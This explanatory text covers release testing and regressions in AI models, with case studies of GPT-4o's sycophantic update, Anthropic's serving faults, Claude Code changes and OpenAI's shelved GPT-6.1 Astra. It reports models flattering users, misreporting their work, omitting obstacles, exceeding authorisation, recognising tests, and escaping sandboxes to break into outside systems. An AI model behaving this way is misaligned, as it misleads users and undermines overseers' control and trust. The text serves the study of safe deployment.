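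A short canary release limits the damage from common faults but is unlikely to reveal rare ones. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 conversations a day, the candidate fails badly in one of every 1,000, and the shop needs two days to notice. The fault would affect 200 customers after a full release, but only two with a canary group of 1%. Two complaints are easy to overlook, though, and a fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 would appear in the canary group only about once in 100 days.

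Monitoring continues after everyone has the new version, because the system hasn't run until then under its full load, with every kind of customer, or for long enough to show slow effects such as people coming to rely on bad advice. If something is wrong, the developer can *roll back*, or return customers to the baseline, as long as it has kept the whole old version in working order. A rollback can't recover refunds that the assistant has already paid. If the failures stop afterwards, the update probably caused them.

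### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it gave pleasing answers at the expense of honest advice. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

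The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 1.2 points towards flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 1.8 points, so separate tests of the three changes could all have come out well. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6 points, and training begins to make flattery more likely.

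OpenAI also tested the combined model. Its offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were already studying emotional reliance on the model. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the candidate. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction and later called that decision "the wrong call".

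The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had just been added as a reward in the update's training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good. Flattery is also pleasant in a single conversation but may cause harm over weeks. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

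A simple invariance test might have exposed the problem. A tester could give the baseline and the candidate the same business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. If the candidate praised the plan much more when it was the user's, and the baseline showed a smaller difference, the update had made the model more sycophantic.

OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began, that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned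 an early trial for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI's promise to heed testers' judgement will be hard to keep, because somebody will feel uneasy about nearly every candidate. OpenAI gave no rule for how much unease is enough to block a release. It could make the judgement firmer by showing testers both versions without telling them which is new, then recording how many find one worse and why.

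### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Claude's problems in August and September 2025 came from three overlapping faults in the software and settings used to serve the models. The weights had not changed since the models passed their tests.

The first fault began on 5 August. Some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a *context window* (the most text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers sent more short requests to those servers, and the share affected reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

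Anthropic has not said how much worse the misrouted answers were. Assume that a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. The fall in average accuracy would then have been

at the start: 0.8% × 20 points = 0.16 points

in the worst hour: 16% × 20 points = 3.2 points

If results change on 10% of items, the usual formula for a paired comparison gives a sample size of about 300,000 items to detect the first drop with 80% power and about 760 to detect the second. A larger benchmark would have been a poor remedy. If engineers had instead deliberately sent the same short requests to both kinds of server, they would have been looking for the full 20-point drop, and about 50 items would have been enough even if 30% of the results changed.

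The average also doesn't show how unevenly the fault affected users. A server that had answered a request was likely to get the follow-up messages too, so a user could have a whole conversation with the wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic applied on 25 August to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle.

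The third bug's history began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, they deployed code that corrected what they took to be the cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding another bug, in the compiler that translates programs into instructions for the chips. Without it, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

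Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary groups. These tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may still complete a task after producing a bad token. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another.

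Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. Engineers deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and it had reached every platform by 18 September. They reversed the change behind the stray characters on 2 September, after eight days. For the compiler bug, they rolled back Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September. They also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the bug there.

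Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. It has also developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use. Continuous testing alone will not catch every routing error. If only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about eight in 1,000 test requests will be affected, so engineers also need to break the results down by server.

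### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained for weeks that the product had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, so this was again a regression without a change to the weights. The changes did not affect the API, through which other companies use the models directly, or the layer that runs the models.

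| Change | In force in 2026 | Main reason that testing did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Tests showed a small loss, which the company accepted |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | It affected only sessions resumed after an hour's break |
| Prompt line that limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | The first set of tests was too narrow |

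Anthropic knew the tradeoff when it made the first change, which lowered the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company reversed the decision when customers said they preferred better answers. A trial in which people used both settings on their own difficult tasks could have shown which one they wanted, while another benchmark would not have helped much.

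The second change was meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation record, so Claude can see why it made earlier edits. When a user came back after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

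The faulty code passed human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. In hindsight, the tests needed to include starting a task, leaving it idle for over an hour, continuing for several turns and comparing the result with an uninterrupted session, because the bug would not have appeared without the break, however long the session.

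Since this was ordinary code, a reader could in principle have found the bug without running it. Anthropic later had two of its models review the code again, with all the related code available. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. After complaints began, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect (an *ablation*) and used a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction at once.

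Anthropic did not report a margin of error for the drop or the number of tests it had run, so chance could explain a drop in one model. Chance is less likely to explain a drop on the same test in two models, and removing a sentence from a prompt is an easy precaution.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files with about 235,000 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first. A test that counts only finished tasks would miss this shift until the hasty edits began to fail. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, although the symptoms fit the three causes it gives.

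Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the Claude Code prompt, along with further ablations. More of its staff will use the exact version that customers have. Changes that might make the model less capable will also go through a *soak period*, a trial before wider release, and then roll out gradually. A soak period would help catch the bug in resumed sessions only if participants left their work for an hour and came back to it.

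### A release that tests stopped

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Internal tests found that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also exceeded its authorisation without asking for further instructions.

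Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the same model was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. But it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. The new version might therefore have scored higher on a benchmark that counted completed tasks, because of the same persistence that made it overstep. OpenAI had let good scores outweigh a vague warning with GPT-4o, but this time it had tests for the behaviour that concerned it and stopped the release because of the results.

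OpenAI had built one test of this kind after its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in the live product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

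Despite that zero, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out supply-chain attacks without authorisation in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Such attacks reach a target through software it depends on. The two results are compatible because the tests put the models in different situations. A developer who had only the first result could have thought the problem was solved.

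OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best case here for testing before release, but the company's public statements at the time described the failures without giving rates. The decision was also easier because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a day later, and the title of Wheatley (2026) makes its appeal clear: *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*.

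Cancelling a release also doesn't prevent harm during training and testing. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after fixing weaknesses that its own agents had found by trying to escape, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

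On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes the similar scores less reassuring. OpenAI found that the model had become easier to *jailbreak* (get round its restrictions with prompts), and then adjusted how the model refuses high-risk requests.

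OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a known regression in how it reports its work. A similar problem was one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The new fault may be much milder, but without comparable rates for the two models, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed or whether OpenAI accepted more risk the second time.

### Which changes require new tests

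The large AI companies publish safety frameworks, their own rules for handling severe risks such as models helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These rules mostly require re-testing when a model's dangerous capabilities increase. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covered new frontier models, smaller updates that brought unexpectedly large gains, and major changes in how an existing model was deployed. A friendlier tone or a limit on the length of replies would not normally trigger re-testing, so the rules would have done little to prevent the failures in GPT-4o and Claude Code.

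Companies often test more than such rules require. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports safety tests of an update to two released models, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of a further model. Both cover jailbreaks, health advice and false statements, among other subjects. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, so those jailbreaks served as a regression suite in the strict sense.

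The list of tests also grows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from early September, has two tests of deception towards users, one about coding and one about a broken search tool. The October report on GPT-6 Sol and Luna adds a test of "blocker deception", which apparently checks whether a model admits what stopped it from finishing a task.

US law generally requires a medical device manufacturer to get fresh clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can get permission for certain changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, the tests and pass marks for each one, and the expected risks and benefits. A change that stays within the plan and passes its tests can go ahead without a new application.

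For example, the plan for a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs might allow retraining on images from a new type of camera, provided that the program still finds at least a stated share of the cases in a fixed set of images. Using the program to detect another disease would fall outside the plan. The manufacturer commits to a pass mark in advance, but it still has to choose the right tests. If Claude Code had needed such a plan, its prompt line would have passed unless the plan included the one test that later showed the 3% drop.
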